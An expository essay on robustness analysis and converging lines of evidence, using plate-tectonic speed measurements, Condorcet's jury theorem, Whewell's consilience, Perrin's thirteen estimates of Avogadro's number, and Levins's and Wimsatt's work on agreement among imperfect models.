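# Robustness analysis and converging lines of evidence in scientific reasoning

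## What it means for a conclusion to be robust

Philosophers of science call a conclusion robust when several independent lines of evidence lead to it, so that it would still have support if any one of them failed. A line of evidence is a model, measurement method, data source or argument that a researcher could in principle use without the others to reach the conclusion. Robustness analysis means varying models, assumptions or methods to see which results persist and why. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) traces the practice of using several means to identify one phenomenon back to Aristotle, and adds that it has seldom been a primary focus. The nineteenth-century term consilience has a partly overlapping meaning.

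Geophysicists can measure the speed of the Earth's tectonic plates, for example, in two ways that have little in common. The first uses magnetic stripes on the seafloor. New rock forms at mid-ocean ridges and, as it cools, locks in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field has reversed many times, so stripes form on either side of a ridge. Geologists dated the reversals from lavas on land, matched those dates to the stripes, and divided each stripe's distance from the ridge by its age. A stripe 99 km from the ridge and 3.3 million years old, for instance, has moved away at 30 mm a year. Macmillan's *Rates and History of Plate Movements* describes this method for students. The second is space geodesy, which uses radio telescopes or laser ranging to satellites to track points on different plates over about a decade.

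In the early 1990s, geodetic plate speeds correlated almost perfectly with those of the standard seafloor model, NUVEL-1 (the coefficient was 0.994), but were on average 6% slower. Either the plates had slowed down recently or one of the timescales was wrong. DeMets, Gordon and colleagues (1994), in *Effect of Recent Revisions to the Geomagnetic Reversal Time-Scale*, attributed most of the gap to the dates of the magnetic reversals. Other researchers had redated the reversals astronomically and found that the old ages were too young, which had made the plates look too fast. DeMets and colleagues multiplied every speed in the model by 0.9562, and the discrepancy fell below 2%. Because the new dates did not come from the satellite data, the match was not guaranteed in advance. The result supports the conclusion that plate motions, averaged over the globe, have stayed steady to within a few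 per cent over spans from years to millions of years. It holds only for the average, because the Pacific and North American plates still showed a significant difference between their recent and long-term speeds.

Agreement between methods supports a claim only about what the methods measure, which is sometimes less than researchers want to know. Geologists have dated the Earth's oldest rocks by several radiometric methods, and according to the USGS's *Age of the Earth*, the consistency of the results gives them confidence that the ages are correct to within a few per cent. But these methods all date the last time the rock was melted or seriously disturbed, so they give only a minimum age for the Earth itself.

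### Chains and convergent arguments

An argument is a chain if every step must hold for the conclusion to follow. In a convergent argument, separate supports bear on the same conclusion, which can stand even if some of them fail, provided enough hold. In an 1868 passage that Wimsatt quotes, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce advised philosophers to trust a cable of many slender fibres over a chain.

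Suppose that an argument has five steps, that each is 90% reliable, and that the steps fail independently. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. In general, if each of m steps fails with probability p, the chain holds with probability (1 − p)^m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. At 90% reliability per step, ten steps give 35% and twenty give 12%. Wimsatt points out that a chain of reasoning is therefore less reliable than its weakest link, whereas the proverb says it is only as weak as that link. If a step fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

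If a yes-or-no conclusion is instead decided by the majority of five separate supports, again independent and each 90% reliable, it is right 99.1% of the time. All five supports are right 59.0% of the time, exactly four 32.8%, and exactly three 7.3%. The whole gain over the chain comes from cases in which one or two supports fail but the conclusion is still right. A five-step chain would need steps that are each 99.8% reliable to match this.

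Wimsatt's formula for parallel supports is even more generous. He counts a success if any one of the m alternatives works, so the probability of failure is p^m, here one in 100,000. This suits backup pumps, which work independently of each other, but it suits evidence less well, because when methods contradict each other there is no simple way to tell which of them is working. The stricter majority calculation goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. His 1785 theorem, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, applies to an odd number of judges who err independently and each have the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority becomes more reliable as the number of judges increases, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

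The condition "better than even" matters, as does the quality of each part:

| Reliability of each part | Chain of five holds | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 32% |
| 60% | 8% | 68% |
| 80% | 33% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 99.9% |

If each support is right less than half the time, adding supports makes the majority less reliable. Most real supports are themselves chains of steps. If each of the five supports is a five-step argument like the one above, which holds 59% of the time, and a broken argument counts as a wrong vote, the majority is right only about 67% of the time. Redundancy therefore helps most when the separate routes are short. Wimsatt similarly argues that reducing a scientific theory to the fewest possible axioms lengthens the derivations and removes the alternative ones, and that both changes make the conclusions less reliable.

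### Replication, sensitivity analysis and quantity of data

Scientists use the word "robust" loosely. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned that there are many notions of robustness, not all equally well justified, and that people who conflate them use the argument for one to support another, where it may not apply. Three practices resemble robustness in the sense used here, and the plate speeds help to tell them apart.

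Replication means using the same method again. A second ship could survey the same ridge and find the same stripes in the same places, which would guard against a faulty instrument or a mistake in the first survey. But the second team would look up the ages of the reversals in the same table, so it would calculate the same inflated speed.

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs within one model. DeMets and colleagues did something close to this when they chose their correction. The new dates implied slightly different factors for slow, medium and fast ridges, between 0.9515 and 0.9573, and they wanted a single factor for all. Moving across that range changes a speed by only about 0.6%, about an eighth of the error in the old time scale, so the choice hardly matters. A sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs that somebody thinks to vary, over a range that somebody considers plausible,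 and that range may be in dispute. Even after the redating, estimates of the remaining error in the reversal ages ran from 1,000 to 20,000 years. Wimsatt applies the word "robust" both to results that persist across the parameter values of a single model and to results that persist across different models, but only agreement across different models can protect against a mistake in a model's structure.

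Finally, taking more measurements of the same kind reduces random error but not any error that all the measurements share. NUVEL-1, like every global plate model before it, left the uncertainty in the dates of magnetic reversals out of its error estimates. When DeMets and colleagues recalibrated the model, nearly every plate velocity changed by a statistically significant amount. More data from magnetic stripes on the seafloor would have shrunk the error bars without correcting the velocities.

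Accumulating similar data can hide something real. Wimsatt retells an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell, in which scientists combined many satellite images of Mars to average out random noise and make the planet's fixed features stand out. This worked, but it also erased the Martian moon Deimos, which was never in the same place twice. The scientists recovered it because they already knew it was there and could adjust the filter.

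### Conditional independence and the likelihood ratio

The 99.1% figure depends on the word "independent", which needs a more exact meaning. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth or falsity of the hypothesis is fixed, learning one of them does not change the probability of the other. For reports A and B and a hypothesis H this means

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H),

where P(A | H) is the probability of A if H is true, and the same equation must hold with "not H" in place of H.

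The strength of a single report is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change belief, is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives the rule that when several reports are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The entry also warns that the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false can almost never be calculated, because it depends on every alternative, including those nobody has yet formulated, so in practice scientists compare a hypothesis with the rivals they have thought of.

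*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If a different test of the same quality, conditionally independent of the first, is also positive, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the clinic instead repeats the first test on the same blood, and whatever caused a false positive the first time is certain to cause one again, the second positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

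The example also shows why the independence has to be conditional. Before any testing, the second test has a 42% chance of coming back positive. After a positive first test, that chance is 56%. The results are correlated, as they should be, because both tests respond to the disease. Tests are useful because of this kind of correlation, which comes from their shared dependence on whether the hypothesis is true. Correlation is harmful when it remains even after conditioning on whether the hypothesis is true.

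The odds form shows that a bare majority of the five supports deserves far less confidence than a unanimous one. A support that is right 90% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the odds start out even, the odds that the majority is right are 59,049 to 1 (9^5 to 1) when all five supports agree, 729 to 1 when they split four to one, and 9 to 1 when they split three to two. In the last case, the two opposing supports cancel two of the others, leaving the same odds that a single support would give. The 99.1% is an average over all these outcomes, taken before anyone has seen the reports.

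All of this arithmetic fails if the supports share a source of error. Investigators who have never communicated are not necessarily independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, because common causes such as the same evidence, the same methodology or the same noisy room can push their judgements in the same direction. Two survey teams on different oceans, for example, could know nothing of each other and still take their dates from the same faulty table. Wimsatt describes this false agreement as a kind of illusory robustness.

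One could try to restore independence on paper by holding fixed the state of the table as well as the truth about the plates. If the table is faulty, the two teams' remaining errors may be unrelated, but each team is also more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's result then reverses, and each additional survey makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The entry on jury theorems treats this as a general dilemma, since holding more shared causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that each judge does better than chance in every circumstance.

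How much weight an agreement deserves therefore depends on how the lines of evidence came about, which can't be determined from the agreement alone. When is agreement good evidence? And do scientific questions supply enough such agreement for anyone to reliably judge a debate between AI systems? *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes one such debate, in which one system splits a claim into subclaims and the other gives each subclaim a probability.

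## Consilience and the counting of molecules, 1840–1913

The word "consilience" comes from William Whewell, a philosopher and historian of science at Cambridge. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (1840, revised 1847), he ranked the evidence for a hypothesis by the kinds of fact it covers. A hypothesis has to fit the facts its inventor set out to explain. It gains support if it also predicts new facts of the same kind, but it may still be false. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted eclipses correctly with a false theory in which the planets moved on circles upon circles. Whewell thought the best evidence comes when a hypothesis explains a kind of fact that nobody had in mind when framing it. He called this a consilience, or jumping together, of inductions.

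His main example was Newton's theory of gravity. Newton found that an attraction towards the Sun, weakening with the square of the distance, explains Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance. The same attraction explained Kepler's other two laws, that planets move in ellipses and that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Nobody had connected the three laws before. Later, the force that astronomers had inferred from the way the Moon and planets disturb each other's orbits turned out to explain the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. This needed no new assumption, because the theory already implied that the Sun and Moon attract each part of the Earth.

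Some of these successes are stronger evidence than others. The equal-areas law follows from any force that points at the Sun, however it varies with distance, so it is weak evidence for the inverse square. Precession is stronger evidence because it concerns the tilt of a spinning body, which is very different from the orbits on which astronomers had built the theory.

Consilience in this sense means that one theory explains several classes of fact, whereas robustness means that several lines of evidence support one result. The two overlap in an example that Whewell took from optics. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the value agreed closely with the one he had already calculated from the colours of thin films.

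Whewell knew of no consilient hypothesis that had later proved false, and he thought there could be none. John Stuart Mill objected in *A System of Logic* (1843) that a hypothesis can account for all the known facts and still be false, because another, perhaps one nobody has thought of, may account for them equally well. He was also unimpressed by successful predictions. The wave theory treated light as a vibration in an elastic fluid, the ether, and Mill thought that if light resembled such vibrations in many respects, it was not surprising that it resembled them in one more. Whewell replied in *On the Philosophy of Discovery, Chapters Historical and Critical* (1860) by comparing successful prediction to reading an inscription whose last letters are covered. He argued that a person who copies the visible letters and then correctly guesses the hidden ones must have understood the text.

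Physicists have since abandoned the ether and replaced Newton's force with general relativity, so both of Whewell's favourite theories were false as he understood them. Yet the wave equations still predict the fringes, and Newton's law still gives the planets' orbits almost exactly. Consilience was a good sign that these theories were partly right, but it did not show which parts were.

### Two ways to count molecules with a microscope

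Nineteenth-century chemists could work out that a water molecule weighs 18 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but not what either weighs. For that they needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in what is now called a mole (32 g of oxygen, for example). According to Scientific American, the Austrian schoolteacher Josef Loschmidt first estimated the number of particles in a given volume of gas in 1865, and the French physicist Jean Perrin later named Avogadro's number.

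Perrin studied Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid. According to the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, the grains move because molecules strike them unevenly from all sides.

His first method relied on the way that a gas thins with height. Gravity pulls the molecules down while their thermal motion spreads them out. At equilibrium the concentration falls by the same factor over every equal step in height, and the step is shorter for heavier particles. Perrin assumed that a grain in water behaves like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion. The number of grains per unit volume at height h is then

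n(h) = n(0) × exp(−N m g h / RT),

where m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Everything in this equation except N is measurable.

Perrin made grains of gamboge, a yellow plant resin, and sorted them by size in a centrifuge. He measured their density, and he measured their radius in three different ways, according to his *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909). He then counted the grains at different depths under a microscope and solved for Avogadro's number, N.

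The encyclopedia entry *Jean Baptiste Perrin* reduces the calculation to a proportion. Oxygen halves in density over a height of about 5 km. If the grains do so over a height a billion times smaller, about 5 micrometres, then each grain, after allowing for buoyancy, weighs a billion times as much as an oxygen molecule. If such a grain has a radius of 0.4 micrometres and is 0.2 g per cubic centimetre denser than water, its mass after correcting for buoyancy is about 5.4 × 10^−14 g. An oxygen molecule therefore weighs about 5.4 × 10^−23 g, and 32 g of oxygen contains about 6 × 10^23 molecules. Because the mass depends on the cube of the radius, an error of 1% in the radius becomes an error of about 3% in N.

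The other method uses the movement of single grains. Einstein reasoned that molecular impacts push a grain in random directions, so that its average squared displacement grows in proportion to time, while the drag of the liquid limits how far each push carries it. Combining the two gives the formula that Softbites' *Putting the controversy over atomic-molecular theory to rest* explains:

average of (displacement)² = RTt / (3π η r N),

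where the displacement is along one direction, t is the time between observations, η is the viscosity of the liquid and r is the radius of the grain. An experimenter notes the position of a grain at regular intervals, squares the displacements, averages them and solves for N. A grain of the size in the last example, in water at room temperature, typically moves about 5.7 micrometres in 30 seconds. In two minutes it moves only twice as far, because the distance grows with the square root of the time.

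These two methods are not fully independent. Both need the radius of the grains, and both assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. Perrin admitted in his 1909 memoir that he could not assert this equality "without hesitation", though he found it plausible enough to be worth testing (English translation, quoted in van Fraassen 2008, *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*).

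### Perrin's thirteen values

Perrin gathered thirteen determinations of N in *Les Atomes* (1913). According to *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, three came from his own experiments on the heights, displacements and rotations of Brownian grains. The table below takes the values from the English translation, Perrin (1916), *Atoms*, and compares them with the value that now defines the mole, exactly 6.02214076 × 10^23, or 60.22 in the table's units.

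| Phenomenon | N (units of 10^22) | Difference from modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | +3% |
| Brownian grains: distribution with height | 68.3 | +13% |
| Brownian grains: displacement | 68.8 | +14% |
| Brownian grains: rotation | 65 | +8% |
| Brownian grains: diffusion | 69 | +15% |
| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point | 75 | +25% |
| Blue of the sky | 60 (?) | −0.4% |
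| Spectrum of a hot black body | 64 | +6% |
| Charged droplets in a gas | 68 | +13% |
| Radioactivity: charge of the particles | 62.5 | +4% |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | +6% |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | +18% |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 | −0.4% |

The question mark is Perrin's own. All four Brownian values are too high, by 8% to 15%. An underestimate of the grains' radius would raise them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the height and displacement values would require errors of different sizes. The radius would have to be 4% too small to account for the height value, which depends on the cube of the radius, and about 12% too small to account for the displacement value, which depends on the radius itself.

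The bias extends beyond Brownian motion. Eleven of the thirteen values are too high, and the other two are almost exactly right. If each value were independently as likely to be too low as too high, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The average of the thirteen is 66.0, nearly 10% too high, so averaging would not have removed the error.

Some of the other methods also shared inputs. Radium ejects alpha particles, which are the nuclei of helium atoms, and Rutherford had counted 34 billion of them per second from a gram of radium. Perrin used that figure to calculate N from the helium that radium produces, from the rate at which radium disappears and from the energy it releases. N is proportional to the count in all three calculations, so an error in the count would have changed all three values by the same factor.

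The count was about 7% too low by modern measurements. Perrin's figure for the decay of radium implied a half-life of about 2,000 years, whereas the modern value is 1,600. This error raised the "radium lost" value by about a quarter, and the low count offset part of that increase.

Perrin also judged which results to trust. Erich Regener's measurement of the charge of alpha particles had put the elementary charge at 4.8 × 10^−10 electrostatic units. In a footnote, Perrin argued that this value was uncertain because recoiling polonium atoms might have added to the charge that Regener collected. The objection was reasonable, but 4.8 is the modern value to two figures, and it gives an N of about 60.3, closer to the true value than any of the thirteen in the table.

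### Would the agreement be a coincidence without atoms?

Errors of 10% or 20% matter little to the larger argument. Perrin thought it remarkable that such different phenomena gave nearly the same number, and that each method's result held when experimenters varied the conditions as much as they could. He concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty".

The philosopher Wesley Salmon made this a common-cause argument in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). He reasoned that if atoms and molecules did not exist, experiments on grains in water, radioactive decay and the light from hot bodies would be unrelated, and their agreement on one number would be an incredible coincidence. If atoms and molecules do exist, the agreement has an obvious cause, because each experiment counts the same things.

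A rough calculation shows how unlikely this agreement would be if atoms did not exist. Perrin's values all lie between 60 and 75, a range that covers about a tenth of the distance between successive powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that, without atoms, each method could have given any value within a single factor of ten. Each new method would then have about one chance in ten of giving a value in Perrin's range, and twelve would all do so about once in a trillion. Because the methods share inputs, fewer than twelve are independent, but even four independent matches would happen by chance only once in 10,000.

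The calculation assumes that the methods would give unrelated numbers if there were no atoms, and a sceptic need not accept this. Perrin pointed out that N can be eliminated from the thirteen equations, which leaves twelve between observable quantities. One of these can be used to predict how fast tiny spheres spread through water, given the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace. A sceptic could accept all twelve as laws of nature and treat N as a constant that happens to appear in the original equations. The agreement would then be no accident, but the sceptic would still have to explain why light from a furnace and spheres in water obey connected laws.

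Any argument from numbers alone has a weak point, because a constant can be the same everywhere without being a count of anything. Experiments on radioactivity made it possible to count individual particles. Each alpha particle produced a separate flash on a phosphorescent screen, and in Rutherford and Geiger's apparatus each one made an electrometer needle jerk. The jerks came two to five times a minute. The two ways of counting gave equal numbers. Perrin took the jerks as a clear demonstration that the radiation consists of separate particles.

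### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen thinks that philosophers have misdescribed what Perrin achieved. On his account, scientists require that all of a theory's significant quantities can be determined by measurement, and that different measurements of the same quantity agree. He calls this requirement empirical grounding. The kinetic theory had long failed to meet it. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, but his results did not yield consistent atomic weights. By 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science.

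Philosophers often quote this remark as an example of prejudice against invisible things, but van Fraassen reads it as a complaint that experiments could not determine the theory's quantities. The theory also failed to predict specific heats correctly. For hard spherical molecules, it predicted a ratio of about 1.67 between a gas's specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume, but experiments gave 1.4. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, said that this discrepancy overturned the whole hypothesis.

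Van Fraassen holds that Perrin completed the grounding, but that his measurements count as measurements only relative to the theory. A count of resin grains gives the number of molecules in a mole only if one already assumes that the liquid consists of molecules and that the grains have the same average energy as those molecules. Someone who doubted the theory would doubt these assumptions too. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin took the atomic structure of matter for granted from the start, and that he modelled molecules as perfectly hard, elastic spheres when other research was already showing that this could not be right. He argues that Perrin's work did settle that physics had nothing to gain from a rival to atomic models, but he finds it strange, though possible, to read the work as evidence that molecules are real.

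Van Fraassen's account explains why physicists cared so much about agreement, and it shows that no single measurement could have converted a determined opponent. It is less convincing against the argument from all the measurements together. To avoid circularity, he adopts the philosopher Clark Glymour's condition that the same measurements could have contradicted the theory. He accepts that Perrin's experiments met it, since the result from Einstein's formula might have differed from the result from the particles' heights. The rivals of the time did not predict Perrin's numbers, and an outcome that the theory requires and that could easily have failed to occur has a likelihood ratio above 1 in the theory's favour unless some rival makes it just as probable.

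Perrin also had an argument that did not depend on numbers. In his account of earlier work, which appears in Le Moyne College's *Jean Perrin (1870-1942)*, he credited Louis Georges Gouy with establishing in 1888 that only molecular agitation could cause Brownian motion. The strength of any argument by elimination depends on how complete its list of alternatives is, and Mill raised this problem for hypotheses in general.

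Historians and philosophers still disagree about how Perrin reasoned. In *The Reality of Jean Perrin's Atoms and Molecules* (2020), Robert Hudson denies that Perrin relied on robustness. He thinks Perrin was calibrating, or checking other methods against one trusted result. *Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories*, from the same year, defends the opposite view, that Perrin made an exceptionally strong argument from the improbability of coincidence. On this reading, the agreement supported both the values and each method's auxiliary assumptions, such as the one about the energy of the grains.

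The closing pages of *Atoms* fit the second reading better, because Perrin appeals there to the agreement of all the methods without privileging any. Calibration would also have been a poor way to find N. If he had judged the other results against his own height value of 68.3, those from displacement, diffusion and charged droplets would have looked best, though all are at least 12% too high. The four most accurate values in the table, between 60 and 62.5, would have been among the five that looked worst.

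The thirteen methods could jointly support the part of the theory that they all used, which was that matter consists of separate units and that a mole contains a definite number of them, around 6 or 7 × 10^23. They could not jointly support assumptions that only some of them needed. For example, calculating N from gas viscosity involved assuming that molecules are spherical, which counting alpha particles did not require. The agreement also did not show that atoms were the smallest units of matter. Perrin had given up the idea that atoms are eternal and indivisible by the time he published the table, and four of his thirteen values came from experiments in which some atoms break apart.

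## Levins and Wimsatt on agreement between imperfect models and methods, 1966–1981

Perrin compared measurements of a single number. In the 1960s, biologists had a related problem with mathematical models. They knew that all their models were false in some respect and wanted to know which results to believe anyway.

The models came from two fields that had developed separately. Population geneticists tracked how common different genes were, usually assuming a constant environment, and ignored the population's age structure and density. Population ecologists tracked the numbers and ages of several interacting species in changing environments, but treated all members of a species as genetically identical. This division made sense as long as evolution seemed far slower than changes in population size. Evidence was growing that the two can happen on similar timescales, so biologists needed models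 that covered both.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the American ecologist Levins (1966) rejected the obvious approach of building a model that includes everything. He guessed that such a model might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations. He thought that even a solution would have been useless, because its algebraic expressions would be too complicated to mean anything to a reader. Faster computers have since weakened the objection about solving the equations, but not the other two.

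Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few parameters that matter to one organism over a short time and computed exact predictions for it. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general predator-prey equations that left out time lags and crowding, hoping the errors would be small or would cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models, often drawn as graphs, specify only whether a quantity rises or falls, or which way a curve bends, and they predict only the direction of a difference, for instance between island and mainland species.

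Even a model as loose as this has artificial assumptions, and the modeller cannot always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Map readers, by contrast, know that distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only paper fibres. For cases where modellers lack such knowledge, Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models all lead to similar results, the result is what he called a robust theorem.

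### Niche width in changing environments

A species' niche is the range of conditions it can live in and resources it can use. Levins's example was the proposition that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches and tend towards polymorphism, the coexistence of several inherited forms in one population. Diverse but predictable environments lead to specialisation instead.

His simplest model has two environments. Each type of organism does best under one set of conditions and worse the further the actual conditions are from it. Suppose, for illustration, that an insect with one generation a year lives in an environment that is 60% wet and 40% dry. A specialist leaves 2 surviving offspring in the conditions that suit it and 0.2 in the others, while a generalist leaves 0.8 in both.

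If wet and dry patches lie so close together that every insect lives in both, growth per generation is the weighted average pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂, where p is the proportion of wet patches and W₁ and W₂ are the offspring left in wet and dry conditions. For wet specialists this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28, which is higher than for the generalists or any mixture of types.

If whole years are wet or dry instead, growth multiplies from year to year, and the long-run growth per generation is W₁^p × W₂^(1−p). For wet specialists this is now 2^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 0.80, so their numbers shrink by a fifth a year. The generalists do no better. But a population of 62% wet specialists and 38% dry specialists averages 1.32 offspring in wet years and 0.88 in dry ones, so it grows by 12% a year and has a broad niche even though no individual in it does.

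The outcome also depends on how much the two environments differ relative to what an individual can tolerate. If a generalist left 1.5 offspring in either environment, a uniform population of generalists would do best in both cases.

Levins's next model has a continuous range of conditions, s, each occurring with frequency P(s). He makes no assumption about how fitness falls off as conditions change, and fixes only the total fitness, C, that the population can spread over the range. When conditions vary in space, the population does best by putting all of C into the most common condition. When they vary in time, the best distribution is W(s) = C × P(s), which makes fitness proportional to each condition's frequency. This curve becomes flatter and wider as the environment becomes more variable. With only two conditions, at 60% and 40%, and C = 2.2, the formula gives 1.32 and 0.88, the same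 values as for the mixed insect population.

Levins used both of these models to find the best possible population, which evolution may be unable to reach. Insects cannot choose to be 62% wet specialists, because the proportions depend on inheritance. Levins therefore added a model in which one gene has two variants, or alleles, and the rules of inheritance restrict which mixtures can occur.

| Model | Main assumption | Diverse but predictable environment | Environment that changes over time |
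|---|---|---|---|
| Two environments | Each type has one best condition | Specialise on the commoner environment | Mixed population, if the environments differ enough |
| Continuous range | Total fitness is fixed | Specialise on the commonest condition | Fitness spread over many conditions |
| One gene, two alleles | Inheritance limits the mixtures | Specialise, unless carriers of both alleles do best on average | Mixed population, if neither environment is too rare |

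The three models agree on the direction of the effect, which is all Levins required, but not on the details. They all measure success in a changing environment by multiplying over generations, so one disastrous year can undo several good ones. This is a reasonable assumption about populations, and it is the kind of common core Levins wanted the models to have. But their agreement cannot confirm an assumption they share, so the theorem is conditional: if growth multiplies over uncertain generations, a broad niche is advantageous. Later research has also raised doubts about whether the niche result is as robust as Levins believed.

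For contrast, Levins gave a result that he considered fragile, which is that species with a high intrinsic rate of increase, r, have smaller average populations. He noted that one can derive it from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population and K is the number that the environment can support, which varies. Egbert Leigh had derived it from a very different model, with many predator and prey species and no K. So two models agreed here as well. Levins traced both results to one feature of the mathematics. A high r speeds up growth when the population is below its limit, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is above it, and nobody had meant r to include that.

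He added that predators, which the model leaves out, can reverse the result. If they kill a fraction m of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − m/r), which rises with r. With K at 1,000 and m at 0.1, a species with an r of 0.2 settles at 500, and one with an r of 0.5 settles at 800.

The result is even more fragile because it also depends on how K varies. Suppose K alternates between 500 and 1,500 for equal periods. A population with a very high r follows K closely and averages about 1,000. One with a very low r hardly responds and stays near 750, the harmonic mean of the two values. Here too, the higher r gives the larger average population.

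### "Independent lies"

Levins summed up his method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The lies are the models' simplifying assumptions. They are independent if different models make different ones, and the intersection is whatever the models imply in common. Taylor (2000), in *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, compares this to old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers could look for the truth where the papers' separate lies overlapped.

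The comparison with newspapers is imperfect because an event can cause newspapers to agree, whereas a model's results follow from its assumptions whatever the world is like. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober pressed this objection in 1993. Taylor similarly argues that until someone compares a model with data, exploring it yields insights about a mathematical system, and their relevance to biology is still to be shown. He adds that Levins never claimed to have a method that guarantees truth. Levins thought a good model generated testable hypotheses about important problems, and he expected scientists to outgrow it.

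### Wimsatt's four steps

Wimsatt took the word "robust" from Levins and in 1981 extended it from models to measurements, experiments, derivations and ordinary perception. His version of robustness analysis has four steps:

1. Examine a variety of independent processes of derivation, identification or measurement.
2. Look for what stays the same in their results.
3. Determine the range of processes over which it stays the same, and the conditions on which this depends.
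4. Explain the cases in which it does not.

The last two steps make this more than a count of agreements. Two models agreed on Levins's fragile theorem, but he rejected it because of why they agreed and how easily the agreement would break.

Disagreement can be just as informative. If two instruments observe the same object and give different results, the object cannot have both properties, so the difference must come from how the instruments interact with it. By working out how, scientists learn about the instruments and can then correct the measurement. The 6% gap between the seafloor and satellite speeds of the Earth's plates led to such a correction. Wimsatt warns that this procedure assumes both instruments measure the same thing and requires a lot of background knowledge.

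A claim can also be hard to give up for reasons unrelated to independent support. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reserve "robust" for results that several derivations support, and use "solid" for anything that scientists treat as secure. A claim can become solid through what Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment, which happens when much other work depends on it. The old dates of the magnetic reversals were wrong but entrenched, because geologists calculated plate speeds from them.

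### Tests with several traits and several methods

Wimsatt's other main source was the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued against operationalism. In its strict version, this view holds that the procedure for measuring a quantity defines it, so intelligence, for example, is whatever a particular test measures. Two tests then measure two different quantities, and neither can be mistaken. Campbell replied that scientists know their instruments are imperfect and spend much of their time improving them. Makers of galvanometers, which measure electric current, keep the needle light and mount it on jewelled bearings so that inertia and friction affect the reading as little as possible. Some irrelevant influences always remain, so Campbell recommended measuring each quantity in at least two ways whose irrelevant influences differ as much as possible.

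In 1959 Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Suppose psychologists measure sociability and diligence, each by questionnaire and by friends' ratings. The two measures of sociability should agree, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. They should also agree better than the sociability questionnaire agrees with the diligence questionnaire, which is part of what they called discriminant validity. If the two questionnaires correlate at 0.6 and the two measures of sociability at only 0.3, the questionnaire scores probably depend more on how people fill in questionnaires than on how sociable they are.

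According to Wimsatt, Campbell and Fiske found that very few of the traits and other constructs of social science did well on both counts. In a later chapter in the volume by Soler and colleagues, Wimsatt recalls that after twenty years Fiske reviewed more than 2,000 citations of the 1959 paper. Most of the citing authors had not used the method, and the few who had achieved disappointingly little with it. Wimsatt and Fiske suspected that in personality research it is especially hard to separate the thing under study from the tools for studying it.

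### Babylonian and Euclidean theories

In discussing theories, Wimsatt drew on the physicist Richard Feynman's 1965 lectures, *The Character of Physical Law*. Feynman distinguished two ways of organising what one knows. Euclidean theorists choose a few axioms and derive everything else from them. Babylonian theorists remember many connected results, treat none of them as the foundation, and can reconstruct a forgotten one from the others. Feynman compared a Babylonian theory to a bridge with more members than it needs. He thought physicists should work as Babylonians because they cannot know which of their present principles will fail.

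Wimsatt supported this with his formulas for serial and parallel reliability. Suppose that each step of a derivation is 95% reliable. A Euclidean who needs ten steps to reach a theorem has a 60% chance of a sound derivation. A Babylonian with three independent derivations of four steps each has a 99.4% chance that at least one is sound. The parallel formula suits derivations better than measurements, since a single sound derivation guarantees that the theorem is true.

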